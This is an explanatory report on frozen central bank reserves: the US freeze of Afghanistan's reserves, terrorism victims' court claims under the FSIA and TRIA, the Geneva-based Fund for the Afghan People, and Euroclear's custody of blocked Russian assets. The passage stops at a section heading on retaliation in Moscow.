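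The New York Fed could at least have tried to bargain. The Treasury issued six humanitarian licences for Afghanistan between September and December 2021, though none covered DAB's reserves. The New York Fed could have asked for a licence to release small sums, for example to support the afghani or pay for particular imports, but it is not publicly known to have done so. It also had less reason to bargain than the American banks in 1980, which had loans to recover from Iran. Anderson thinks the New York Fed and the Justice Department worried that transferring the $3.5 billion while creditors' court orders were pending could break federal law. If so, the New York Fed mainly wanted to protect itself legally, and waiting for a judge was a good way to do that.

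The New York Fed could not put the assets out of reach either, because it is an American public institution with vaults in Manhattan. DAB could have moved its reserves earlier, but a custodian in another country would also have had to decide who spoke for DAB, and at the time no country recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. The IMF is not an American bank, but it withheld Afghanistan's special drawing rights within three days of Kabul's fall. Only gold or cash held in Afghanistan would have avoided the problem, and the Taliban would have seized it when they took Kabul.

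### The effects on banks, the currency and prices

Afghanistan's economy shrank sharply after August 2021, but the freeze was one of several shocks. Donors suspended aid, the cash shipments ended, and foreign banks had to consider the sanctions on the country's new rulers. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the American hold on the reserves "arguably contributed" to the economic breakdown, along with international sanctions and the loss of development aid. That caution seems right, because the effects of shocks that began in the same week are hard to separate.

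The afghani was already falling fast before the Treasury acted on Sunday, so the freeze cannot have caused the first part of the drop. The Taliban's advance and the halt to cash shipments are more likely causes. The freeze then kept DAB from using its reserves to slow the fall.

Ahlman (2022), in *Biden's Decision on Frozen Afghanistan Money Is Tantamount to Mass Murder*, attributes much more to the freeze. He describes depositors cut off from their money, unpaid teachers, importers without capital, and inflation much steeper than in the rest of the world. He also cites warnings from international organisations that nearly 10 million Afghans were close to starvation. He argues that war, drought and a severe winter created the conditions for the crisis, but that the seizure of the reserves and US sanctions directly caused it.

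The freeze explains some of these effects better than others. Afghan banks imposed tight limits on withdrawals, and a central bank with access to its reserves could have supplied them with dollars. Importers would have benefited in the same way. The freeze is a weaker explanation for unpaid teachers, because their wages come from the government's budget, which foreign aid had helped to fund. DAB could have lent its reserves to the government to cover wages, but that would have left it fewer dollars each month to defend the currency.

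Aid delivery in 2022 also suggests that the cash shortage itself did damage. The US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) found that humanitarian aid had resumed by then, but sanctions and the lack of cash made it difficult to deliver. The United Nations responded by flying in dollar notes. It told SIGAR that Afghan banks could not take part in international wire transfers and that too little domestic currency was circulating. The shipments had passed $2.9 billion by January 2024, according to SIGAR's *Cash Shipments to Afghanistan* (2024), and a later SIGAR review put the total at $3.8 billion or more.

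The UN bought these notes through a money services business, which got them from the New York Fed. So the institution holding DAB's blocked reserves was also supplying dollars for use in Afghanistan. The shipments funded aid organisations' work and did not add to DAB's reserves, but they show that part of the cash shortage could be eased without lifting the freeze. Even without the freeze, foreign banks could still have refused to handle Afghan transfers.

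### The arguments over keeping the money

The American case for the freeze was at first about what the Taliban might buy with the reserves. Moneyness gave the example of DAB selling $50 million of Treasury bills or gold to pay for weapons. Republican senators Rubio and Portman (2021) urged the Treasury to resist any release, which they called a "resource windfall" for people in direct conflict with American interests. Biden later argued that blocking the money preserved it for Afghans. Anderson largely agrees, because the blocking order also stopped creditors from collecting before the government could intervene.

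DAB called the February 2022 plan an "injustice" and argued that all the money belonged to the Afghan people. The Soufan Center (2022) reported that many Afghans and civil society groups agreed, and judged that the decision further weakened the economy. Shah Mehrabi, an economist in Maryland who sat on DAB's supreme council, said that releasing only part of the reserves would go on hurting millions of families. The Taliban had already appealed to Congress in November 2021 (Asia-Plus, *Taliban asks U.S. Congress for release of Afghanistan's central bank assets*, 2021). Their spokesman later objected to spending the reserves even on Afghans' behalf, saying that reserves were for stabilising the currency and strengthening the financial system (Forever Wars, *U.S. Rejected Taliban Seat on Board of Fund Controlling Afghanistan's Wealth*).

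Much of this dispute depends on whether DAB was still independent. In February 2022, Ahlman cited American economists who had helped design the bank and believed it was. Its board still had two American members. But Sullivan wrote in a 2026 dissent that the Taliban had filled the bank's leadership with loyalists, including people the United States had designated as terrorists. Both accounts may be accurate for their dates. If so, the argument for trusting DAB was stronger in the first months, when the economy most needed dollars, than it was later.

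Even then, the danger of a Taliban windfall was a much better reason to refuse DAB the whole $7 billion than to refuse it small, monitored sales of dollars. The government could have licensed such sales, but it would also have had to certify someone to sign for them. Anyone it accepted from outside the Taliban would have needed the cooperation of the central bank, which the Taliban controlled.

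## Can courts give a central bank's frozen assets to creditors?

Victims of terrorism tried to collect from DAB's reserves while the US government was deciding what to do with them. In September 2021, two groups with judgments against the Taliban served the New York Fed with writs of attachment covering billions of dollars, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Use of Afghanistan's Foreign Reserves to Satisfy Judgments Against the Taliban*. Courts usually protect a central bank's property from creditors, but the US Congress has made exceptions for terrorism victims, some of whom won about $1.75 billion from Iran's central bank. The Taliban's creditors have so far collected nothing from DAB.

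### Why courts usually protect central banks

Before 1976, the State Department advised American courts on which foreign states should have immunity, and foreign governments lobbied the department for favourable advice. Congress then passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA), which gave these decisions to judges. The act treats immunity from suit separately from immunity from execution, which protects a state's property. Immunity from execution is broader, so a creditor can win a case against a foreign state and still be unable to collect.

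Section 1609 of the act makes a foreign state's property in the United States immune. Section 1610 lists exceptions, many of them for property in commercial use. Section 1611(b)(1) restores immunity for property that a foreign central bank holds "for its own account", unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived it. If a government waives its own immunity in a bond contract and then defaults, the bondholders might be able to seize a building in New York that the government rents out to shops, but not the Treasury bills that its central bank holds as reserves, unless the waiver explicitly covered those too.

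The House of Representatives committee that considered the bill in 1976 feared that seizing reserves would damage foreign relations and discourage other countries from keeping money in the United States.

The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property (2004) has a similar rule. It lets creditors seize some state property that is in commercial use, but under Article 21 a central bank's property never counts as commercial. A state can still consent to a seizure or set property aside to pay a claim. The convention needs 30 ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by 2025, though courts cite parts of it as evidence of customary international law.

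### How a freeze can expose reserves to creditors

The main American exception is section 201(a) of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which lets victims of terrorism collect from blocked assets. The Second Circuit's *Havlish v. Taliban; Aliganga v. Taliban* (2025) sets out the section in full. The victim needs a judgment against a "terrorist party", which can be a terrorist, a terrorist group, or a state that the United States has designated as a sponsor of terrorism. The US government must have blocked the assets, and they must belong to the terrorist party or to its "agency or instrumentality". The victim can collect compensatory damages, which cover the harm suffered, but not punitive damages.

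Section 201(a) applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and the Supreme Court has read this phrase to override central banks' immunity. A freeze can therefore remove the legal protection of a central bank's reserves. For example, if a designated state's central bank keeps $1 billion in New York, section 1611(b)(1) shields the money from victims who hold judgments against that state. Once the president blocks the money, those victims can ask a judge to give it to them.

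TRIA makes frozen assets less useful as a bargaining chip. Carter could cancel creditors' attachments in 1981, but a president who now saves blocked assets for a future deal may lose them to creditors first. The president can waive the act only for certain diplomatic property.

But creditors can lose their claim to an asset if it stops being blocked. Victims of a 2016 Taliban attack tried to collect a $138.4 million judgment from a New York account in the name of Prominvestbank, which they alleged was an agency or instrumentality of the Taliban. The Second Circuit ruled against them because the account was no longer a "blocked asset", so TRIA did not apply to it (Mealey's, *Victims Of Taliban Attack Cannot Use Bank's Assets To Satisfy $138M Judgment*, 2025).

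### A statute for one pool of Iranian money

Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, owned bonds in New York through a chain of custodians. Clearstream, a securities depository in Luxembourg, held them in an account at Citibank, and from 2008 an Italian bank, Banca UBAE, acted as an intermediary between Clearstream and Bank Markazi. The Citibank account was not in Bank Markazi's name. Clearstream later paid $152 million to settle the US Treasury's claim that it had broken sanctions by holding securities for Iran in this way.

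Victims of attacks that American courts had blamed on Iran found the bonds anyway and obtained court orders restraining them in 2008. The group grew to more than 1,000 victims and relatives, many of whom had lost family members in the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, which killed 241 American servicemen.

President Barack Obama blocked Bank Markazi's property in February 2012, which let the victims rely on TRIA. The bank could still argue that bonds held in other institutions' names were not its assets under TRIA. In August, Congress settled the matter with section 502 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, which identified the assets by the docket number of the victims' case. To order payment, a judge essentially had to find that Iran had a beneficial interest in the assets and that nobody else had a constitutionally protected one. The bonds had by then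 become about $1.75 billion in cash.

Bank Markazi argued that Congress had decided a pending case, a power the Constitution leaves to judges. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–2 in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* in April 2016. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that Congress may change the law and apply the change to a pending case, even if this makes the result almost certain. She added that Congress and the president had long controlled the immunity of foreign states. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He thought Congress had picked the winner by setting conditions that it knew the victims could meet.

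Roberts's description of what Congress did is hard to dispute, but Bank Markazi's immunity from execution came from one statute, and Congress could remove it with another. Congress has also removed immunity outside terrorism cases. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court* page, the Court held in *Exxon Mobil v. Cimex* in June 2026 that the Helms-Burton Act removes Cuban state agencies' immunity from suits brought under the Act.

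### The money at Clearstream in Luxembourg

Clearstream held about $1.68 billion more for Bank Markazi on its books in Luxembourg. The victims asked a New York court to make Clearstream bring this money to the United States. Congress helped them again in December 2019 by extending its 2012 statute to cover it, and in March 2023 a federal judge ordered Clearstream to hand the money over.

The Second Circuit overturned that order in November 2024. It held that Congress had lifted the immunity of the assets but not Bank Markazi's own immunity from suit. A lower court then had to consider whether the case could continue against Clearstream alone.

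Clearstream had a strong reason to resist because it faced courts in two countries. In 2018 Bank Markazi sued it and Banca UBAE in Luxembourg for about $4.9 billion, including the assets already lost in New York. In 2021 a Luxembourg court barred Clearstream from transferring the remaining assets under a foreign judgment that Luxembourg had not recognised. If Clearstream paid the victims anyway, it might have to pay Bank Markazi the same money again.

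Creditors would also have found it hard to get an American judgment recognized in Luxembourg. In 2019 a court there refused to enforce one that September 11 families had won against Iran, because it found no basis in international law for removing Iran's immunity. The assets in Luxembourg were therefore much safer from American creditors than the bonds at Citibank. But Bank Markazi could not withdraw them, and had to sue its custodian to try to get them back.

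### Certain Iranian Assets

Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in June 2016, two months after losing *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*, in a case called *Certain Iranian Assets*. The United States had not accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so Iran relied on a 1955 friendship treaty in which each country agreed to protect the other's companies.

The treaty was a poor way to defend a central bank. In 2019 the ICJ held that it could not hear Iran's claims based on sovereign immunity, because the treaty did not cover them. On 30 March 2023 it held, by ten votes to five, that it could not hear the claims about Bank Markazi's property either. The treaty protected "companies", and the court found that the bank did not count as one because it had bought its bonds as part of its sovereign function as a central bank.

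The public role that normally gives a central bank immunity therefore excluded Bank Markazi from the treaty's protection. The ICJ never decided whether taking the $1.75 billion was lawful.

Iran had more success with its claims on behalf of other Iranian companies. The court held that the United States had treated them unreasonably and had expropriated some of their property without compensation. It gave the two governments 24 months to agree on an amount of compensation, and said it would set the amount itself if they did not. Iran cannot easily bring a similar case over later seizures, because the United States ended the treaty in 2019.

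### The claims on DAB's $3.5 billion

Biden's 2022 plan set aside some of the money for Afghans and left the other $3.5 billion for victims to pursue in court. Two groups sought it. The first had sued the Taliban over al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. They had no judgment yet, so they wanted a court to hold the money in case they won. The second group, mainly September 11 families and insurers, already had judgments because the Taliban had never appeared in court, and they wanted the money itself.

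The embassy victims had no court judgment, so they could not use TRIA and had to rely on the FSIA. Judge Valerie Caproni granted them a provisional attachment in March 2022, after hearing only their side. She withdrew it in February 2023 because DAB was Afghanistan's central bank and its property was immune.

Judge George Daniels ruled against the September 11 families the same week, following most of a recommendation from a magistrate judge, Sarah Netburn. He gave two main reasons. First, TRIA allowed courts to seize property but did not remove DAB's separate immunity from their jurisdiction. Second, he could not treat DAB's money as the Taliban's without recognising the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, which only the president can do. TRT World's *9/11 families cannot seize Afghanistan's $3.5B central bank funds* quotes him as saying that the families were entitled to be "made whole",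 but not with a central bank's funds.

The Second Circuit upheld both results on 26 August 2025 by two votes to one, but for partly different reasons. Judge José Cabranes wrote that the State Department still listed Afghanistan among 197 independent states, even though it recognised no Afghan government. An Afghan law from 2003 gave the state ownership of DAB's capital. DAB was therefore an agency of a foreign state, and the embassy victims could not attach its money.

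Cabranes at first agreed with the September 11 families on TRIA, holding that the act overrides a central bank's immunity from both suit and execution. He did not decide the question of recognition. The families still had to show that DAB was the Taliban's agency or instrumentality. Under the court's earlier decisions, they could do this by proving that the Taliban carried out a material function through DAB, that DAB gave the Taliban material services, or that the Taliban owned, controlled or directed DAB.

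### Eight days in August

By the time the victims went to court, the Taliban clearly controlled DAB in practice. But Cabranes held that courts must decide whether DAB was the Taliban's agency on the day the government blocked the assets, which he took to be 15 August 2021, the day Kabul fell. The Taliban did not appoint its own acting governor of DAB until 23 August, so DAB was not yet its agency on that day and TRIA did not apply.

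Cabranes reasoned that if a terrorist group takes over an asset's owner only after the asset is frozen, the asset has never served the group. This argument makes sense as a matter of fairness but is weaker as a reading of the text, because TRIA refers to "the blocked assets of that terrorist party" and gives no date for deciding whose assets they are.

The choice of date is also open to question. TRIA defines blocked assets as those frozen or seized under particular emergency powers, and it is unclear whether the government used such powers before Biden's order of February 2022. By then the Taliban had run the bank for almost six months, so the families would have had a much better case if the court had used that date. But the families had given 15 August in their brief, and nobody contested it. They may not have known how much the date would matter, because according to the Second Circuit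 dissent, the parties never briefed or argued the timing rule.

Judge Richard Sullivan, who wrote that dissent, would have assessed DAB's status as of the time the victims sought the money. He also argued that Afghanistan no longer met the court's legal test for a state, because it was not under the control of its own government and could not conduct foreign relations. In his view, the FSIA did not protect the reserves, and the lower courts should have applied New York's ordinary rules on seizing property.

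The problem with Sullivan's argument is that a country's reserves would lose their protection when its government collapsed, which is when nobody can defend them in court. The majority's approach has a different drawback. If presidential recognition settles whether a country is a state, judges must rely on the executive for part of a decision that Congress meant them to make. In a later dissent, Sullivan warned that courts would have to give Disneyland immunity if a president recognised it.

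The victims asked all the Second Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. The court refused on 19 March in *Havlish v. Taliban; Aliganga v. Taliban* (2026), with five of the 13 judges dissenting. Judge Steven Menashi, one of the dissenters, accepted that the president decides whether Afghanistan is a state, but doubted DAB's immunity because of the Taliban's control over its staff and working conditions.

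A commentary on the Transnational Litigation Blog, *Second Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc*, criticises this focus on control. It argues that many governments deliberately keep their central banks independent, so a bank should not lose its immunity because the state has little control over it. It argues that immunity should depend instead on whether the bank does sovereign work such as setting monetary policy. The commentary finds flaws in every opinion in the litigation but agrees with the result.

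### Whose money would pay the victims?

The victims argue that Congress passed TRIA to let people like them collect from any available terrorist assets in the United States. They have waited more than two decades, and the Taliban has no other known American assets on this scale. Their judgments total roughly $17 billion, according to Khaama Press' *31 US States Back 9/11 Victims Seeking $3.5 Billion*. If they won all the remaining reserves, they would recover about 21 cents on the dollar before legal costs.

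Their opponents reply that the Taliban did not earn or save this money. DAB had only $90,000 in foreign exchange reserves when the Taliban lost power in 2001, and most of the reserves it built up over the next 20 years came from international donors. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *In Victory for Afghan People* reports that Afghan and Afghan-American groups believe the money belongs to the Afghan people and should be used to relieve the humanitarian crisis. On this view, seizing it would make Afghans pay for the crimes of a group that now rules them by force.

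In 2022, the US government took no position on whether TRIA covered the reserves. But according to TRT World's *US judge*, it asked the judges to read exceptions to immunity narrowly because seizures could interfere with the president's foreign policy and prompt challenges to American property abroad.

The reply is a better argument about who should bear the loss than about what TRIA means. Congress could have expressly exempted money that a terrorist group inherited from a government it overthrew, but it did not. Congress has also compensated victims in other ways. In 2015 it created a fund, financed partly by penalties for sanctions violations, for people with judgments against state sponsors of terrorism. In 2022 it approved $2.7 billion in catch-up payments from that fund for some September 11 families. Judgments against the Taliban do not qualify for the fund, although many of the same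 families also hold judgments against Iran.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The victims asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Second Circuit's ruling. Iowa and 30 other states supported them on 5 October. The states argued that the timing of the freeze is irrelevant under TRIA, according to WWNR Radio's *McCuskey Joins 31-State Coalition Seeking Frozen Taliban Funds for 9/11 Families*.

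Afghanistan's representative at the United Nations, who does not speak for the Taliban, urged the Court to reject the case. *Afghan UN Rep Tells Justices To Not Review Central Bank Suit* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports his argument that the Afghan people cannot compensate the victims.

On 16 November the Court invited the Solicitor General, who represents the US government there, to give an opinion, according to Lyskawa's *Justices Seek SG's View On $3.5B In Frozen Afghan Assets* (2026). By early December it had not decided whether to hear the case. The Court usually waits for the Solicitor General's answer, which can take months, and often follows the advice on which cases to take.

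### Immunity from courts, but not from presidents

DAB has won at every stage since 2023 but still cannot withdraw any of its frozen assets. The FSIA protects its property from attachment and execution, which courts order for creditors. The relevant parts of the UN convention likewise deal with measures connected to court proceedings, so neither gives DAB a clear way to challenge a blocking order. Whether immunity stops a government from confiscating reserves outright is a separate dispute.

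The executive also influences how much protection an owner has in court. It decides which states to recognise, and under the Second Circuit's rule, whether victims may take an asset can depend on when the executive blocked it. A quick freeze protected DAB's reserves from the Taliban's creditors. If the Treasury had waited until September to block them, the creditors might have been able to take them.

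The executive can also put money beyond creditors' reach. In 2022 it licensed the transfer of DAB's other $3.5 billion to Switzerland while the September 11 families were still in court. If the Supreme Court turns the families away, the remaining $3.5 billion will stay in its blocked account at the New York Fed until the government releases it.

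## Did moving Afghan reserves to Geneva make their custody neutral?

Later in 2022, the $3.5 billion that the Treasury had licensed for transfer moved from the New York Fed to the Fund for the Afghan People, a foundation in Geneva. Neutral custody can mean that the assets are outside the countries in dispute, that neither side controls them, or that creditors cannot seize them. The move took the money out of the United States and put it largely beyond the reach of American creditors, but it changed control much less, because a US official can still block any payment.

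### How the money left New York

Two Afghan economists ordered the transfer. Anwar ul-Haq Ahady ran DAB from 2002 to 2004 and was later finance minister. Shah Mehrabi, the Maryland economist on DAB's Supreme Council, had called for giving DAB limited access to its reserves to help keep prices stable, according to SIGAR (2024). The State Department certified the two men under section 25B, the rule on who may sign for a foreign state's account. It had used the same rule in 2019 to give Juan Guaidó, Venezuela's opposition leader, authority over some Venezuelan accounts.

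On 25 February 2022, a federal court in New York ruled that the creditors' writs did not cover the licensed half of the money. Ahady and Mehrabi founded the Fund under Swiss law that September and had the money sent to its account at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which provides banking services to central banks. The US Department of State's *The United States and Partners Announce Establishment of Fund* (2022) describes the BIS as an intermediary that does not help govern the Fund or approve its payments. But the Treasury told SIGAR that the BIS would do its own review before any money left the account.

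The money was now in the Fund's name instead of DAB's. The US government says its long-term goal is to return whatever the Fund does not spend. The Fund's statutes let it transfer money to DAB only if its trustees vote to do so. No event obliges the Fund to pay, whereas in 1981 Algeria's central bank had to order payment once it received the certificate that the hostages had left Iran.

### Four trustees, four vetoes

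The Afghan Fund lists Ahady and Mehrabi as co-chairs of its board. The other trustees are Ambassador Leitner, who heads the Asia Pacific Division of the Swiss foreign ministry, and Jonathan Greenstein, the acting under secretary for international affairs at the US Treasury.

The Swiss and US governments each chose their own representative. Ahady and Mehrabi got their seats as the Fund's founders, but they had the money to found it only because the State Department had certified them. The department objected when SIGAR wrote that it had "selected" them, saying it had "identified" and "certified" them, but SIGAR saw no real difference. Tom West, the department's special representative for Afghanistan, had said publicly of the choice, "This was not an open and democratic process." The department would not tell SIGAR how many other people it had considered.

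Every board decision must be unanimous, although a trustee who abstains does not block it. If Ahady, Mehrabi and Leitner voted to spend $50 million on imported electricity for Afghanistan and Greenstein voted against it, the money would stay at the BIS. The other three cannot change the rule over his objection, because amending the statutes also takes a unanimous vote. They could remove him for cause, such as a breach of his duties to the Fund, but the US government would choose his successor.

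Greenstein cannot spend the money alone either, since any of the others can stop him. The State Department also told SIGAR that Ahady and Mehrabi would not necessarily lose their seats if the department withdrew their certification. Washington therefore gave up some power when the money left New York, but it kept the power to block spending, which it most needs if its aim is to keep the money from the Taliban.

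DAB has no seat on the board. Mehrabi told SIGAR that he had argued unsuccessfully for a technical member from DAB, and the Treasury said the board had never agreed to invite one. Mehrabi is still on DAB's Supreme Council, so he might have to abstain from a vote on returning money to DAB. Other Afghans have little say. The trustees agreed at their first meeting to set up an Afghan Advisory Committee, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout of Fund for the Afghan People Board Meeting* (2022), but the Fund's website now lists the selection of committee members as cancelled.

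### What the Fund may pay for

The statutes allow almost anything that benefits Afghans. Their examples include supplying Afghan banks with cash, keeping up payments on the country's debts, supporting the exchange rate and transferring money to DAB. The State Department's announcement added electricity imports and fees for SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages. The statutes would also allow humanitarian aid, but US officials and trustees have said that the Fund is not meant for it. Ahady said this was because Afghanistan's humanitarian needs were far larger than the Fund.

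The US government has set three conditions for supporting a return of the money to DAB. DAB must show that it is independent of political influence, have adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and undergo an outside assessment and accept an outside monitor. The Treasury also sent these conditions to DAB in a letter in September 2022. They are American policy, but the American veto makes them binding in practice.

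An assessment funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), completed in March 2023, found some things to praise. DAB had kept most of its staff and seemed to be following the previous government's regulations. It had also cancelled every money transfer licence and issued new ones under stricter rules, which cut the number from 2,700 to 753. But DAB's three top officials were senior Taliban figures under US and UN sanctions, and they appointed the head of the unit that is supposed to stop money reaching people under sanctions. The Taliban's supreme leader had also banned fines on institutions that broke banking rules.

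The Treasury called this assessment preliminary and said in September 2023 that DAB had met none of the conditions. When SIGAR asked whether replacing DAB's governor and his deputy would help, the Treasury only repeated what it had already published. A Taliban government that wanted to comply would not know what changes would be enough. As of October 2023, the Fund's trustees from outside the US government had not seen the assessment. In December, the Treasury said it had since given them a copy.

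### Four years without a payment

The Fund had $3.69 billion at the end of September 2023. By the end of 2025 it had $4.11 billion, according to its audited accounts (Afghan Fund, 2026). That was about $170 million more than a year earlier, a return of a little over 4 per cent. At an online conference in July 2026, Ahady said the Fund had $4.2 billion, including about $700 million in investment returns, and had spent nothing (Ariana News, *Afghanistan, Uzbekistan discuss expanding transit cooperation and advancing railway projects*, 2026). His total is unaudited but fits the trend. Contrary to his claim about spending, the Fund has used a small part of its interest for operating costs.

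In June 2023, the trustees did agree in principle on one possible use of the Fund's money, which was to pay Afghanistan's overdue debts to development banks so that the country would remain eligible for support. Alexandra Baumann, then the Swiss trustee, had estimated the World Bank arrears at around $5 million, an amount the Fund was earning roughly every ten days. Mehrabi was unenthusiastic because he thought the finance ministry should pay. Afghanistan cleared its World Bank arrears that November without the Fund's money, but it was still behind on its debts to the Asian Development Bank in December.

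The Treasury explained that the Fund would pay nobody until it had a compliance programme to keep money from criminals and people under sanctions, including members of the Taliban. Such a programme makes sense for payments inside Afghanistan, but SIGAR questioned why a direct payment to a development bank would need one. After meeting in June 2025, the trustees planned to meet again that autumn (Afghan Fund, 2025), but they did not do so until June 2026, in Washington. They then approved the last two parts of the control system, a disbursement policy and a conflict-of-interest policy. This removed the main procedural reason for not paying, but by early December 2026 there was still no public sign of a payment.

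### The arguments over preserving the money

The American and Swiss governments defend the Fund mainly as a safe place for the reserves. In 2022, the State Department noted that DAB had lost access to accounts worldwide, not only in the United States. The Fund gave the money an owner whose instructions a bank could accept. The Swiss government's *Switzerland commits to Afghanistan's future* (2022) presents the Fund as a way to preserve assets for later while spending part of them. Baumann told Swissinfo that "the DAB in its current form is not a fit place for this money", since nobody could guarantee that it would benefit Afghans.

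The Taliban called the Fund "unacceptable" and a violation of international norms, and DAB had already objected to the plan behind it. But the Taliban also oppose returning the money to the United States. In January 2025, SIGAR (2025) suggested that the Trump administration and Congress might examine returning it to US "custody and control". The Taliban's economy ministry replied that this would be unacceptable (Gul 2025, *Taliban decry US claims about frozen Afghan assets*).

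In 2024, SIGAR complained mainly that the Fund had spent nothing on Afghans and that its safeguards were weak. US officials had promised "robust safeguards" when they announced the Fund, but more than a year later SIGAR found no controls aimed specifically at diversion to the Taliban. This had done no harm, since the Fund was not paying anyone. Congress had also set SIGAR to close on 31 January 2026, which would end its scrutiny of the Fund.

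Humanitarian campaigners object more to the delay. Swissinfo's *Why Afghanistan’s reserves remain stuck in Switzerland* puts the Fund's assets at about a quarter of Afghanistan's yearly economic output. It quotes Masuda Sultan, a co-founder of the campaign Unfreeze Afghanistan, calling the reserves "literally the wealth of the poor". Guidelines for the Fund from a UCI Law clinic (2023) criticise the trustees' "full discretion" over how they run it.

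Ahady conceded in July 2023 that the board had been less active than he had expected, but said it had achieved much of its objective by preserving the assets. This is consistent with the statutes, which list "protect" and "preserve" among the Fund's purposes. But in late 2022, he and Mehrabi had suggested that the Fund might do more, such as auction currency to steady prices or pay for new banknotes. Baumann's argument is a good one against handing $4 billion to DAB, but it does not explain why the Fund could not pay a foreign electricity supplier or a development bank directly.

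### Location, creditors and control

The move to Geneva gave the reserves a different host government but does not rule out another freeze. Switzerland itself is blocking 6.8 billion francs of Russian central bank assets, according to Report.az's *Switzerland's frozen Russian asset haul climbs above $10B* (2026). Dollar payments by the Fund would also normally pass through New York, where the United States could stop them.

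The money is much safer from creditors than it was. Part of that protection came before the move, when the New York court held that the writs did not cover the money. But while it stayed in New York, a higher court might have disagreed, or Congress might have passed a law like the one that gave Bank Markazi's bonds to terrorism victims. Those victims have had far more trouble reaching the bank's money in Luxembourg. To reach the Fund's money, creditors would probably have to persuade a Swiss court that a foundation for the Afghan people should pay the Taliban's debts.

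Switzerland added its own protection in February 2024 by signing an agreement on privileges and immunities with the Fund. The Swiss government's *Federal Council signs agreement on privileges and immunities* (2024) lists protecting the assets as one of the agreement's purposes. The half of DAB's reserves that stayed in New York has so far also been protected from the creditors' claims, but only through years of litigation that may still reach the Supreme Court.

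The arrangement is least neutral in who controls the money. The trustees must agree unanimously, so the money stays where it is whenever they disagree. This favours whichever side is content to wait, which has been the United States rather than DAB. DAB once needed a Treasury licence and a signatory the State Department accepted. It now needs the agreement of a board on which a Treasury official has a veto and two of the other three trustees are the signatories the State Department accepted.

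The United States can no longer take the money back by itself. If it followed SIGAR's suggestion, it would need the other trustees' consent. Dissolving the Fund also takes a unanimous vote, and the remaining assets would then have to go to Afghan public-interest bodies with similar aims. Under its agreement with the Fund, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et le Fund* (2024), Switzerland guarantees the Fund's independence and freedom of action. Washington could still pressure the trustees, one of whom works in Maryland, but any of them could refuse.

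## What could Euroclear do when told to freeze Russia's reserves?

Euroclear could not lawfully refuse the EU's order to freeze Russia's reserves, and there is no public sign that it tried. It stopped carrying out the Bank of Russia's instructions on 28 February 2022. The blocked Russian cash on its books has since passed €200 billion and earned it billions in interest. But a Moscow court has ordered Euroclear to pay damages worth about 22 times its own capital. Euroclear has fought hard over these consequences but has not challenged the freeze itself.

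### What Euroclear is

The American bank Morgan Guaranty developed the Euroclear system in Brussels in 1968, according to the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea* (2026). Its purpose was to settle trades in eurobonds, which are bonds sold outside the country whose currency they use. The group now consists of Euroclear Bank in Brussels and national depositories for Belgium, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Its parent is the Belgian company Euroclear Holding, whose shareholders are mostly financial institutions and public investors, including funds owned by the Belgian and French states.

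Euroclear Bank keeps both securities and cash for its clients. The securities belong to the clients and do not appear on the bank's balance sheet, but the cash does because the bank owes it to them. This is why the group held €46 trillion in custody in September 2026 while the bank's balance sheet was only €244 billion.

Under the February 2022 ban, Euroclear could no longer carry out an instruction from the Bank of Russia to sell a French government bond, move it to another depository or pay out the cash from it. The EU later froze the assets of Russia's National Settlement Depository (NSD), which held securities at Euroclear for many private Russian investors, so they lost access to their money too.

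### How securities turned into €204 billion of cash

The freeze stopped payments to Russia but not to Euroclear, so cash from maturing bonds and interest piled up at Euroclear Bank. Each year, more of the reserves changed from securities in the custody records to cash on the bank's balance sheet.

Euroclear's balance sheet included €193 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2025, according to Kommersant's *Банк России взял курс на арбитраж* (2025). The total was €195 billion at the end of that year, according to Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026). It rose to €200 billion in March 2026, €202 billion in June and €204 billion in September. Most of this belongs to the Bank of Russia, but some is owed to other sanctioned Russians. In December 2025, The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Sues Euroclear as EU Advances Plan* (2025) put the state's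 share at €185 billion.

Accounts differ on why the total is still growing. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) says that Euroclear adds part of its investment income to the blocked account. That is hard to reconcile with the EU's position that Russia has no claim to this income. Euroclear's explanation, that blocked interest payments and redemptions keep accumulating, is more convincing. Exchange rates may also matter, since the cash is in several currencies.

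Euroclear reinvests this cash, as EU rules on bank capital expect it to, in ways that keep its risk low. The interest that it earns and need not pass on to the Bank of Russia is its windfall income. Interfax's *Euroclear's income from frozen Russian assets down 23% in Q1* (2026) gives the figures for the first four years, and Euroclear's report of 30 October 2026 adds the most recent one:

| Period | Interest earned on sanctioned Russian assets |
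|---|---|
| 2022 | €0.8 billion |
| 2023 | €4.4 billion |
| 2024 | €6.9 billion |
| 2025 | €5.0 billion |
| January–September 2026 | €3.6 billion |

Income rose at first because the cash balance grew and interest rates climbed. It fell in 2025 because rates came down, even though the balance kept growing. Euroclear earned roughly 2.6 per cent on the cash that year.

Since 15 February 2024, Euroclear has had to hand most of the resulting profit to the EU, which uses it to support Ukraine. It set aside €3.3 billion for this levy in 2025. By August 2026 it had made five payments totalling about €8 billion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The levy does not cover 2022 and 2023, when the Russian cash earned €5.2 billion before tax. Euroclear says it keeps the rest of its Russian profits as a buffer against future losses. Complying with the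 freeze has therefore been very profitable for Euroclear so far.

### Retaliation in Moscow

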